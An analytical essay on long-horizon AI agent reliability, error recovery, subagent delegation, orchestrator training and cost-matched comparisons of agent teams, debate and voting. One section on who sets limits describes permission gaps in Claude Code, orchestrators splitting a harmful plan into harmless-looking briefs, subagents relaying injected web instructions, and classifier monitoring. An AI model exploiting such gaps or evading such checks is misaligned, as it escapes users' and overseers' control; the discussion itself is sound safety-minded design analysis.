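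In one test, the model received all the words in a single turn, and the goal was to find the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about one in 540. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, passed 100.

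These models are from 2025, and there seem to be no results on this test for models from late 2026. The available evidence on newer models comes from less controlled settings. Anthropic ran several of its models on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and let them summarize their own records when these grew too long. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup.

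A single agent therefore does hand work off to itself on very long tasks, but newer models lose less information when they do. Anthropic also let models play Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and kept a file of lessons from its own failures.

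### Why recovery changes the arithmetic

Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after its first mistake, and they acknowledge that this ignores self-correction. In much real work, an early mistake does no harm if the agent fixes it before finishing.

Suppose each step an agent takes has a 1% chance of breaking a working program and a 10% chance of repairing a broken one. Under p^s, the agent would almost never finish 1,000 steps without an error. But the user only needs the program to work when the agent stops. The chance of that settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, whether the agent stops after 100 steps or 100,000. If the agent can test the program and keep going until the tests pass, it will do better.

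Other mistakes are permanent, such as paying the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a file, and the p^s formula still applies to them. This suggests voting only on irreversible steps, which would take fewer calls than MAKER's approach. If one step in 100 is irreversible, asking the model three times on those steps adds only 2% to the number of calls, although the model may have to read a long record for each extra call.

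### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

If agents recover from errors, they should do better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. An analysis by Gus Hamilton in early 2026 seemed to find exactly this. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for machines whose risk of breaking down changes with age. It adds one number, κ (kappa), to Ord's half-life model:

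chance of success = 2^(−(T/h)^κ)

T is again the task's length and h the half-life. The risk of failure is constant if κ = 1, as Ord assumed, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, adds that Hamilton found no link between κ and a model's size. Ord accepted that the risk probably declines during a task.

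The difference matters most far from the halfway point:

| Task length, as a multiple of h | Success with constant risk | Success with κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 32% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5% |

If the risk of failure falls during a task, an agent has a better chance of completing long tasks, but it can achieve high reliability only on shorter ones. An agent that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes, compared with 14 minutes under constant risk. So if Hamilton is right, there is a stronger case for checking an agent's work on short tasks.

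He may not be right about the cause. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the risk curve can fall even if the risk never falls during any task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 74% on 20-minute tasks and 25% on ten-hour ones, and nearly all its successes on the ten-hour tasks come from the easier kind. A constant risk that gave 74% at 20 minutes would give about one in 10,000 at ten hours, so an analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

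Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, succeeding four times in a row should be as hard as succeeding once on a similar task four times as long. The horizon for four straight successes would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, or shorter if the risk fell during the task. Zhao cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría in which it averaged a little over two fifths of the ordinary horizon across models, which suggests that the risk rises during a task.

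Attempts launched together may share an equipment fault, which would bias the result in the same direction, so Zhao also compared attempts from different batches. For five leading models on METR's older set of tasks, the results were still evidence against a constant or falling risk. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the pattern could also arise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty for an AI. To settle this, researchers would need to vary the length of the same task, as Sinha and colleagues did. METR's curves are therefore not evidence that agents have learned to recover, though outcome training gives good reason to expect it.

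### Harnesses that go stale

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) is the clearest published account of a company removing structure because its models no longer needed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would rush to finish a task as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers changed the harness to clear the context from time to time. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in the same harness, so the resets were useless. Anthropic concludes that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

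Old assumptions built into a harness can also limit a model's performance. Many harnesses return every tool result to the model's context. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter those results, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) extended the advice to subagents, recommending that many businesses move the work of routers, planners and specialist subagents into one main loop. The single agent sees short descriptions of its tools and of "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs, and loads the full versions only when it needs them. Anthropic argues that an agent that has seen every earlier result can connect them, that loading instructions on demand keeps the context short, and that newer models can handle more than most teams expect. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026),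 a German report on the article, notes that Anthropic also cut the standing instructions in Claude Code by more than 80% for its newer models.

The evidence behind the advice is thin. The reported speedup of about two times comes from one unnamed customer that compared its multi-agent system with a single loop. Anthropic says that a single agent with skills "frequently" beat subagents on quality at several companies, and often cost less, but the article gives no scores or prices. A month earlier, Anthropic's *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* used the word "consistently" for what appear to be the same comparisons. Anthropic also sells the models and offers a kit for the migration, and KIberblick reasonably calls the article partly advertising.

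Anthropic's own example, as KIberblick describes it, is a customer-support agent that became faster after the merger but broke one of its procedures. The main agent answered a question about a delivery date without looking up the date, which the shipping specialist would have done. In one example in the article, a fault appeared in only one of two runs, so a company that tested each case once could easily have missed it.

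The subagents in these companies were also very different from microagents. They mirrored the company's departments, with one for invoices and another for returns, and often needed the same data. Removing them therefore provides some evidence about splitting work by department, but very little about voting on small steps. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably harms performance, tasks can run in parallel, or one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

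Anthropic expects some structure to remain useful as models improve. It advises developers to consider requiring a user's confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, and it keeps passwords and access keys where code written by Claude cannot reach them. It chose not to rely only on limiting each key's permissions, because that would mean guessing what Claude could do with a limited key. Such barriers don't compensate for a weak model, and they become more important as models get stronger.

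### Firms that do not know their own processes

A more practical weakness of fixed workflows is that somebody has to know the steps. Mollick describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped how their companies actually worked. The teams found duplicated effort, unofficial ways of getting things done, and whole processes whose output nobody used. Organizational theorists describe such companies with the garbage can model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers meet more or less by chance.

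A designer who divides such work into steps must first work out how it is done, and may automate steps that should not exist. An agent trained on outcomes could skip this. The firm would describe a good sales report, and the agent would find its own way to produce one. Mollick leaves open whether this will work or whether the undocumented details will matter.

I expect the answer to depend on how well a firm can judge results. Many firms cannot say what makes a report good until a customer complains, and feedback that late is of little use for training. METR's finding that judgment lags behind coding fits this, since tests can score code automatically.

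### Search also scales

Voting is more compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson than it first appears. Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as two methods that win by using more computing. Deep Blue won largely by search. Sampling many answers and keeping one is a simple form of search, and MAKER's voting rule contains no knowledge of the Towers of Hanoi. A user who wants more reliability can raise the required lead in votes and pay for more calls.

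Sutton's argument counts against the other parts of MAKER, where people decided how to divide the task and what information to give each call. But these parts are hard to remove while keeping the vote, because answers to larger pieces of work rarely match.

Sutton also gave no timetable, and he granted that human knowledge helps in the short term. A company choosing a system for next year may do well with a hand-built workflow if it expects to discard parts of the workflow later. The lesson doesn't cover the safety of the methods that win, and it is not a reason to avoid dividing a task when the model has learned where to divide it.

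## The case for letting the model divide the work

MAKER's designers chose how to divide its task into steps, while an end-to-end trained agent may not divide its work at all. Some researchers favor a third approach, in which a trained model decides during the task whether to split the work, how finely, and which agent gets each part. Their main reason is that a good division often depends on what the agent finds along the way. For example, nobody can tell before a search begins whether a question will lead to three documents or three hundred.

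### How delegation works

When Claude Code delegates a job to a subagent, the main agent writes a brief describing the job. According to Anthropic's documentation, the subagent starts with this brief, its own standing instructions and usually the project's instructions. It doesn't receive the main agent's conversation history, and it sends only its final report back to the main agent.

Suppose a subagent reads 50,000 tokens of files and returns a 1,000-token summary, and the main agent then makes 40 more calls. The summary adds 40,000 tokens across those calls, whereas the files would have added 2 million if the main agent had read them itself. Even if caching cuts the price of repeated text to a tenth, the summary costs as much as 4,000 full-price tokens and the files would have cost as much as 200,000. The subagent also rereads the files during its own loop, but only until it returns the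 summary.

A handoff can lose information in both directions, because the main agent may leave something out of the brief and the subagent may leave something out of the summary. Claude Code partly addresses this with a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the main agent's whole record but still returns only its result. The caching discount applies to the copied text, so a fork costs less than a fresh subagent when the job needs the same background. However, a fork lacks the short context that is one of the main reasons to delegate.

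Subagents can also launch subagents. Claude Code allows three layers by default, with up to 20 subagents running at once and no limit on the total in a session. OpenClaw, another agent, allows five layers by default (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*). In one of Anthropic's examples, a reviewer launches a verifier for each problem it finds. This is similar to MAKER's checking of small pieces, except that the model chooses which pieces to check, and a single verifier checks each one instead of several voting.

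### Anthropic's research system

The best-known early example is the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent, Claude Opus 4, plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, this system outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched one step at a time and failed, while the lead agent split the work among subagents and succeeded. This task suits delegation unusually well because looking up one company's board doesn't require knowing another's.

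The two systems used very different numbers of tokens. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, reports Anthropic's figures that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system typically uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the extra tokens. ZenML, a software company that summarized the post, notes that token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work is better than giving one agent the same number of tokens. It is better evidence that subagents let a system use more tokens than one context window can hold.

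Anthropic has since advised many businesses to merge their specialist subagents into one loop, yet it lets subagents in Claude Code launch further subagents. This may be because people had designed the business subagents in advance, whereas in Claude Code, Claude writes the subagents' briefs itself. Coding and customer service also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Training a lead agent

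A model can learn to delegate by reinforcement learning, much as it learns to plan. The most detailed public account is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the company's Agent Swarm, a lead agent called the orchestrator creates subagents as needed and runs them in parallel.

Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training software treats their reports like any other tool result. Moonshot chose this design because a score on the final answer does not show which agent was responsible. The answer can be correct despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong even when all but one of the subagents did good work.

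The reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (launching subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first term rewards launching subagents, because an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Rewarding launches alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, after which the reward depends only on the final result.

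The training tasks still favor delegation. Moonshot designed many of them so that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. An orchestrator trained this way should learn to divide wide searches, but whether it will recognize tasks it shouldn't divide is less certain.

Moonshot also limits the time a run may take, which it measures in critical steps. It divides the run into stages and adds up, for each stage, the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent:

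critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest subagent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch five subagents. Four need 10 steps each and the fifth needs 40. The stage takes 41 critical steps, although the agents take 81 in total. Launching ten more 10-step subagents would leave the figure at 41. Splitting the 40-step job into four equal parts would reduce it to 11. The measure therefore rewards dividing the longest job rather than simply adding agents.

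Other measures are easier to inflate. If speedup means total steps divided by critical steps, adding ten useless subagents in this example would raise it from 2.0 to 4.4 without changing the user's wait. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which also trains a lead agent to write briefs, warns about redundant subagents for this reason and reports speedup alongside answer quality and total tokens. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tested models as orchestrators, similarly found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but its measured time saving was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

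Critical steps measure time but not money, so an orchestrator trained on them gets little reward for saving tokens. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* warns customers that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks. Several later projects try to correct this. *E³-Orch* (2026) includes execution cost in the reward. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate controller to end a run early when further exchanges between agents would not be worth the wait.

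Delayed feedback is another difficulty. An orchestrator may launch several subagents, each working for dozens of steps, before it receives any score. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) therefore also trains the orchestrator on what each subagent reports when it finishes.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot's main result is that its swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from different sources. Moonshot measured how long each system took to reach a given score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 units to over 7, and the swarm's from about 0.6 to 1.6. The swarm's time grew by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 3.9 for the single agent, although Moonshot describes the swarm's time as nearly constant.

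The help page says the swarm is about 4.5 times faster in general, but that figure is the top of this range. The page also reports that the swarm cuts critical steps by about 40% on the web-search test BrowseComp, which would make it only about 1.7 times faster there. BrowseComp questions probably allow less parallel work, because one clue often leads to the next.

The swarm also scored higher. On WideSearch it reached 79.0%, against 72.7% for Kimi K2.5 alone and 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On BrowseComp it reached 78.4%, against 60.6% for Kimi K2.5 alone. But a single Kimi K2.5 that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, 3.5 points below the swarm, so most of the swarm's 17.8-point gain was possible without subagents.

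Newer models soon exceeded that score. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 83.2% according to The Decoder, and 86.3% as a swarm according to Verdent, a company that publishes guides to coding agents. In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reported 91.2% for a model that summarized its own record when the record grew too long, and 90.4% with a million-token context window and no summarizing. On this test, a better model with a larger window raised the score more than a swarm did. A swarm's advantage in speed is likely to outlast its advantage in score, because a single loop still has to take its steps one after another.

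Evidence from industry comes largely from one company. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found that Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system it covered whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Other companies may train theirs this way without disclosing it.

Moonshot's swarm is also far from massive decomposition. It now runs on Kimi K3 and is limited to 300 subagents and about 4,000 tool calls per task. A task that reached both limits would average about 13 calls per subagent. These jobs are smaller than many that Claude Code delegates, but a microagent takes only one step, and MAKER used more than three million calls.

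### Small models for narrow jobs

Dividing a task could also save money by letting cheaper models do much of it. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should handle most of an agent's requests, which are comparatively simple but are customarily all sent to one large general-purpose model. The paper also outlines a procedure for moving existing agents to small models.

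Using a small model for some calls could save a lot of money, but the work that still needs the large model limits the saving. Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much per token and can take over calls that use 70% of the tokens. The bill falls to 37% of its original level. If a fifth of the small model's work fails and the large model has to redo it, the bill rises to 51%. This assumes that detecting failures costs nothing. An undetected failure could cost far more than the small model saves.

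The Towers of Hanoi run, which used a small model to save money, supports the argument, but each call made only one move. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, small models lost accuracy sooner than large ones over many steps. The case for small models is therefore stronger for microagents than for subagents that work through dozens of steps.

A small model might also be able to divide the work. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained one on a modest amount of data, using 4,470 successful runs and then reinforcement learning on 3,742 math questions. Another model had answered each of these questions correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. However, each problem allowed at most 12 rounds with four parallel calls in each, so the experiment provides little evidence about jobs that take thousands of steps.

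Products have adopted the idea only in part. Moonshot began its training with small subagents but moved to larger ones, and the subagents in its K2.5 swarm ran on K2.5 itself, which has about a trillion parameters. In Claude Code, user-defined subagents run on the main agent's model by default, though Anthropic suggests using its cheaper Haiku model to control costs. When the main agent runs on Claude Fable, the built-in search subagent often runs on Claude Opus, which is one tier lower but still not a small model. Anthropic earns more when customers use larger models, so its defaults are not neutral evidence about what works best.

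### Who sets the limits

People who want decomposition for safety have reason to object to letting the model divide the work. In MAKER, a reviewer can read the prompt template before the run and know what every call will receive. An orchestrator writes its briefs in free text during the run, so a reviewer can't check them beforehand. If every agent launched five subagents, three layers would produce 155 briefs.

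Briefs that each look harmless could also add up to a harmful plan, with no subagent seeing enough of it to recognize the harm. The steps in a fixed workflow could hide a harmful plan in the same way, but other people can inspect that workflow before using it.

Training on results does not by itself teach an orchestrator to stay within its instructions, and none of the three terms in Moonshot's reward measures whether it does. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets small problems or unclear instructions, and recommends stating the limits explicitly. Verdent says that users of the K2.6 swarm cannot inspect or adjust how the swarm decides that a subagent has stalled.

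A developer can still limit what a subagent can do without knowing what its brief will be. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but has no tool for editing them. Claude Code can also run a script before each command. In another of Anthropic's examples, the script lets a subagent read from a database but blocks any command that would change it. This block does not depend on the model following instructions. One agent also cannot approve another's request for permission or change its settings, since only the user or the permission system can do that.

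These limits must be set up carefully. If the main session approves file edits automatically, Claude Code ignores a stricter permission mode on a subagent. If a user grants a subagent's request for the rest of the session, the main agent gets the same permission. A subagent without editing tools may still be able to change files if it has access to the command line. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, the orchestrator chooses each subagent's goal, tools and budget, so those choices protect the user only if someone else has restricted the orchestrator's options.

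Permissions also do little to prevent misleading information. A subagent that can only read may still return a false summary or repeat instructions an attacker hid in a web page. Claude Code scans reports for text that imitates its own messages and marks what it finds, but the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious. When Claude Code is in the mode that approves actions automatically, a classifier checks each subagent's tool calls and reviews its work before the main agent receives the report. This check happens during the run rather than before it, and its reliability depends on the classifier's accuracy.

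A designer could combine the two approaches by fixing the boundaries only around actions that are hard to undo. For example, the model could divide an accounting job in any way, but it would have to submit every payment on a form with a recipient and an amount. An ordinary program would compare the form with the approved invoice before releasing any money.

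## What extra samples and extra agents buy at equal cost

Teams of agents, such as Anthropic's research system, often score higher than a single agent but also cost more. If the extra spending explains the gains, a company could get them by letting one agent think longer or running it several times, but it needs the extra agents if the gains come from dividing the work. Researchers have to give the competing designs the same budget to find out which explanation is right.

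### Why a single answer is a poor comparison

Researchers often compare a team of agents with a single pass, in which the model answers once. Suppose five agents debate a question for three rounds and read one another's latest answers before each new round. They make 15 calls, and in ten of those calls the agent also reads four other answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as the debate:

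independent answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

A debate with five agents (K = 5), three rounds (T = 3) and answers that make up half the tokens in a first-round call (r = 0.5) costs as much as 35 independent answers. Comparing it with one answer therefore measures the effect of paying for 34 more attempts as well as the effect of debate.

A budget can mean tokens, money, running time or tool calls, and two systems can be equal on one of these but differ widely on another. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 models to compare a three-round debate among three agents with a vote among nine independent samples. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but the debaters also had to read one another's messages, so the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. The debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three tests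 of math, general knowledge and common sense. It had no advantage over the nine-sample vote on any of the tests, and scored 2.3 points lower on the common-sense test.

The systems' costs do not always have to match exactly. If the cheaper system scores at least as high, the result counts against the more expensive one, because the extra spending did not help it. If the more expensive system scores higher, either its structure or its larger budget could be the reason.

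### Five answers, with and without a debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested two small open-weight models on seven sets of questions. Averaged over the 14 combinations, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote among five agents that never debated was right 74.7% of the time. Five agents that debated and then voted were right 71.5% of the time, which is 4.5 points better than a single run but 3.2 points worse than voting without debate.

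As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, that vote uses only the answers the five debaters gave before reading each other's. The debate therefore includes all the calls needed for the vote, plus more. Sampling five answers added 7.6 points, and the discussion then lowered the score by 3.1.

The average makes debate look worse than it typically was. One model fell from 99% to 76% on simple arithmetic, and without that case the average loss is 1.6 points. Debate did better than the vote in six of the 14 combinations, worse in seven and the same in one. With longer debates, the average fell to 69.5% at three rounds and 69.1% at five.

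Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each of five agents has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. In a debate, the answers an agent hears are also right 60% of the time on average, so hearing them does not raise its own chance of being right. It does make the agents' answers more alike, and if all five end up agreeing, their vote is no more accurate than a single answer. This model only counts answers, so it leaves out the possibility that agents find good arguments more persuasive than bad ones. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debaters corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but voting produced at least as large a gain with the same number of written tokens.

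Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured the loss of independence in debate directly, using five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 250 multiple-choice exam questions. After three rounds of debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error.

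In another version, each debater received messages about a different question instead of its peers' real messages. The score was 55.0%, so the messages' content seems to have contributed very little.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including the one by Choi and colleagues. Five of the studies tested the same teams against both a single pass and a set of independent samples. The teams beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the set of samples.

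Only 15 of those 53 wins were originally clearly larger than chance, so many of them were probably due to chance. The 70 surviving wins are not all evidence for teamwork either, because many of the studies did not report whether the samples cost as much as the team.

Across 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched opponents, the teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not score higher in 74% of them. The gap was 5.1 points against sampled opponents and 1.2 points where both sides had the same limit on thinking tokens or turns. These averages describe the nine chosen studies rather than the whole field, since six were skeptical audits and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations. One study found small gains of 1.3 and 2.7 points for two kinds of team using roughly comparable compute.

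The largest exception was an expert-built workflow that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested on the SMFR benchmark. It scored 96.5% for $555. A five-sample vote by GPT-5 scored 57.0%, and automatically designed teams, which cost up to $9,239, scored between 20.2% and 63.0%. The expert workflow also had specialized tools, so we can't tell how much the division of work contributed. Still, someone who knows the job can sometimes build a far better system than more sampling would give.

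### Spending the tokens on thinking

A model can also use extra tokens to think longer before it gives a single answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to itself before answering. They used four models and two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The average scores for the single agent and three of the teams were:

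| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain of agents | Debate | Independent answers, one chosen by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, none of the designs had room for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a point.

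Independent sampling did badly on small budgets because splitting the budget left too little thinking for each sample. It caught up once each sample had enough. This suggests giving each sample adequate thinking before adding more samples. A microagent's step may need little thinking, and sampling would then become worthwhile at a much smaller budget.

The chain of agents often used more of the token limit than the single agent did. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 200 to 300 thinking tokens alone and about 500 in the chain. The chain lost despite using more tokens, which strengthens the result against it. Tran and Kiela did not count the tokens the agents read, which also favored the teams.

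Their explanation relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A message that an agent writes based on its full record cannot contain more information about the answer than the record does. A perfect reader of the whole record would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of the message. Real models are imperfect readers, so a team could still do better when the record is hard to use.

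To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text in various ways. The chain beat the single agent when they replaced 70% of the text with random words, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences. Dividing the work seems to help more with misleading text than with text that is merely longer, though none of these texts was as long as the record of an agent that has worked for hours.

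### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

These were all questions a model could answer without taking any action. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that use tools, in 260 configurations that combined up to nine models with five designs on six benchmarks. One design was a single agent, and the other four used several agents. In the first of these four, a lead agent directed the rest. In the second, the agents discussed the task as equals, and the third combined both arrangements. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers.

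The results for the single agent and for teams with a lead agent were:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
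| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The finance tasks divided easily. One agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. A single agent did these searches one after another and covered too little of the material.

In the PlanCraft benchmark, the single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. In the team, one agent handled the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. All four team designs did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

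The agents that worked separately had the worst PlanCraft score, 17.0%. Their design is weaker than voting because the program that joined their answers did not compare them or discard the wrong ones, so the result is no evidence against taking independent samples and then voting.

The token budgets were probably not equal in practice, although Kim and colleagues describe them as matched. Teams with a lead agent averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token. The PlanCraft loss is still convincing, since the extra turns did not prevent it. The finance gain is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the extra work, although a gain of 28 percentage points is much larger than anything debate achieved in the other studies.

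### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and concluded that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A team has less room to improve on a strong agent but still has the overhead of coordination. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). If it were general, better models would make teams useless for more and more jobs.

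Some results give reason to doubt the threshold. Single agents scored almost the same on Finance Agent (34.9%) and Terminal-Bench (34.4%), yet adding a lead agent greatly improved the Finance Agent score and lowered the Terminal-Bench score. On WorkBench, single agents were already well above the threshold, but agents that discussed the task as equals scored slightly higher still, at 66.4%. How well a task divides appears to explain the effect of extra agents better than the single agent's score does.

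The statistical support for the threshold is also weak. Kim and colleagues calculate it from an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. That interaction is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark.

Each of the 16 checks used only 20 tasks, so chance alone could produce some of the pattern. A single agent that solves 11 of 20 partly through luck will tend to look better than its team, and an unlucky one will tend to look worse. In one case, a team using the small model GPT-5 nano solved seven tasks, while the single agent solved one.

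Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a similar turning point in the data from the nine studies and found none. The audit also notes that scores near the maximum have less room to improve, and that a threshold is hard to separate from differences between benchmarks and model families. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), is more cautious and calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

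### Fifty web apps

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by Vals AI, which benchmarks AI models, tested two much newer ones, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model built 50 web applications from written specifications. Another agent then tested each app by clicking through it, and the score is the share of tests the app passed.

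Each model worked alone and as a team, in which a lead agent could hand parts of the job to as many as five subagents at once. Each also worked at two effort settings, medium and maximum, which control how much the model thinks.

| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Mean cost per app | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | Single | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
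| Sol, maximum | Single | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | Single | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | Single | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, mostly because every subagent rereads its own record on each call. Only one of the four score differences was statistically significant, the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort (p = 0.005), and it remains significant after correcting for testing four pairs. The other three results don't rule out an effect. For Opus at maximum effort, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

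Sol's medium-effort team was reasonable value. It cost $1.85 more than the single agent, or about 25 cents per extra point. Raising the single agent to maximum effort cost about 32 cents per extra point and took three times as long, but it reached a higher score. Choosing a better model worked at least as well as either. Opus alone at medium effort scored 91.5%, slightly higher than Sol's best team, and cost $4.08, less than Sol alone at maximum effort.

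Running times depended on how the lead agent divided the job. Sol's lead split the app among parallel subagents within the first few minutes, which saved almost 11 minutes at maximum effort. The Opus lead usually began by writing a description of how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. At maximum effort, the Opus teams took 2.3 times as long as the single agent.

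Vals AI did not compare Sol's medium-effort team with repeated single runs at the same price. The team cost as much as two and a half single runs, so a company could instead build the app twice, run its own tests on both versions and keep the better one. Without that comparison, Sol's gain shows that a team can be worth buying, but not whether the gain came from dividing the work or from spending more. Vals AI also ran each setup only once.

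### Voting is half of the decomposed design

Much of this evidence counts against agents that talk to each other, which MAKER's voters never do. In the three sets of debate experiments, plain voting among independent answers matched or beat debate, and Meyerson and colleagues use such voting on every step. If anything, the results support their use of voting, but they provide little evidence about splitting the task into steps.

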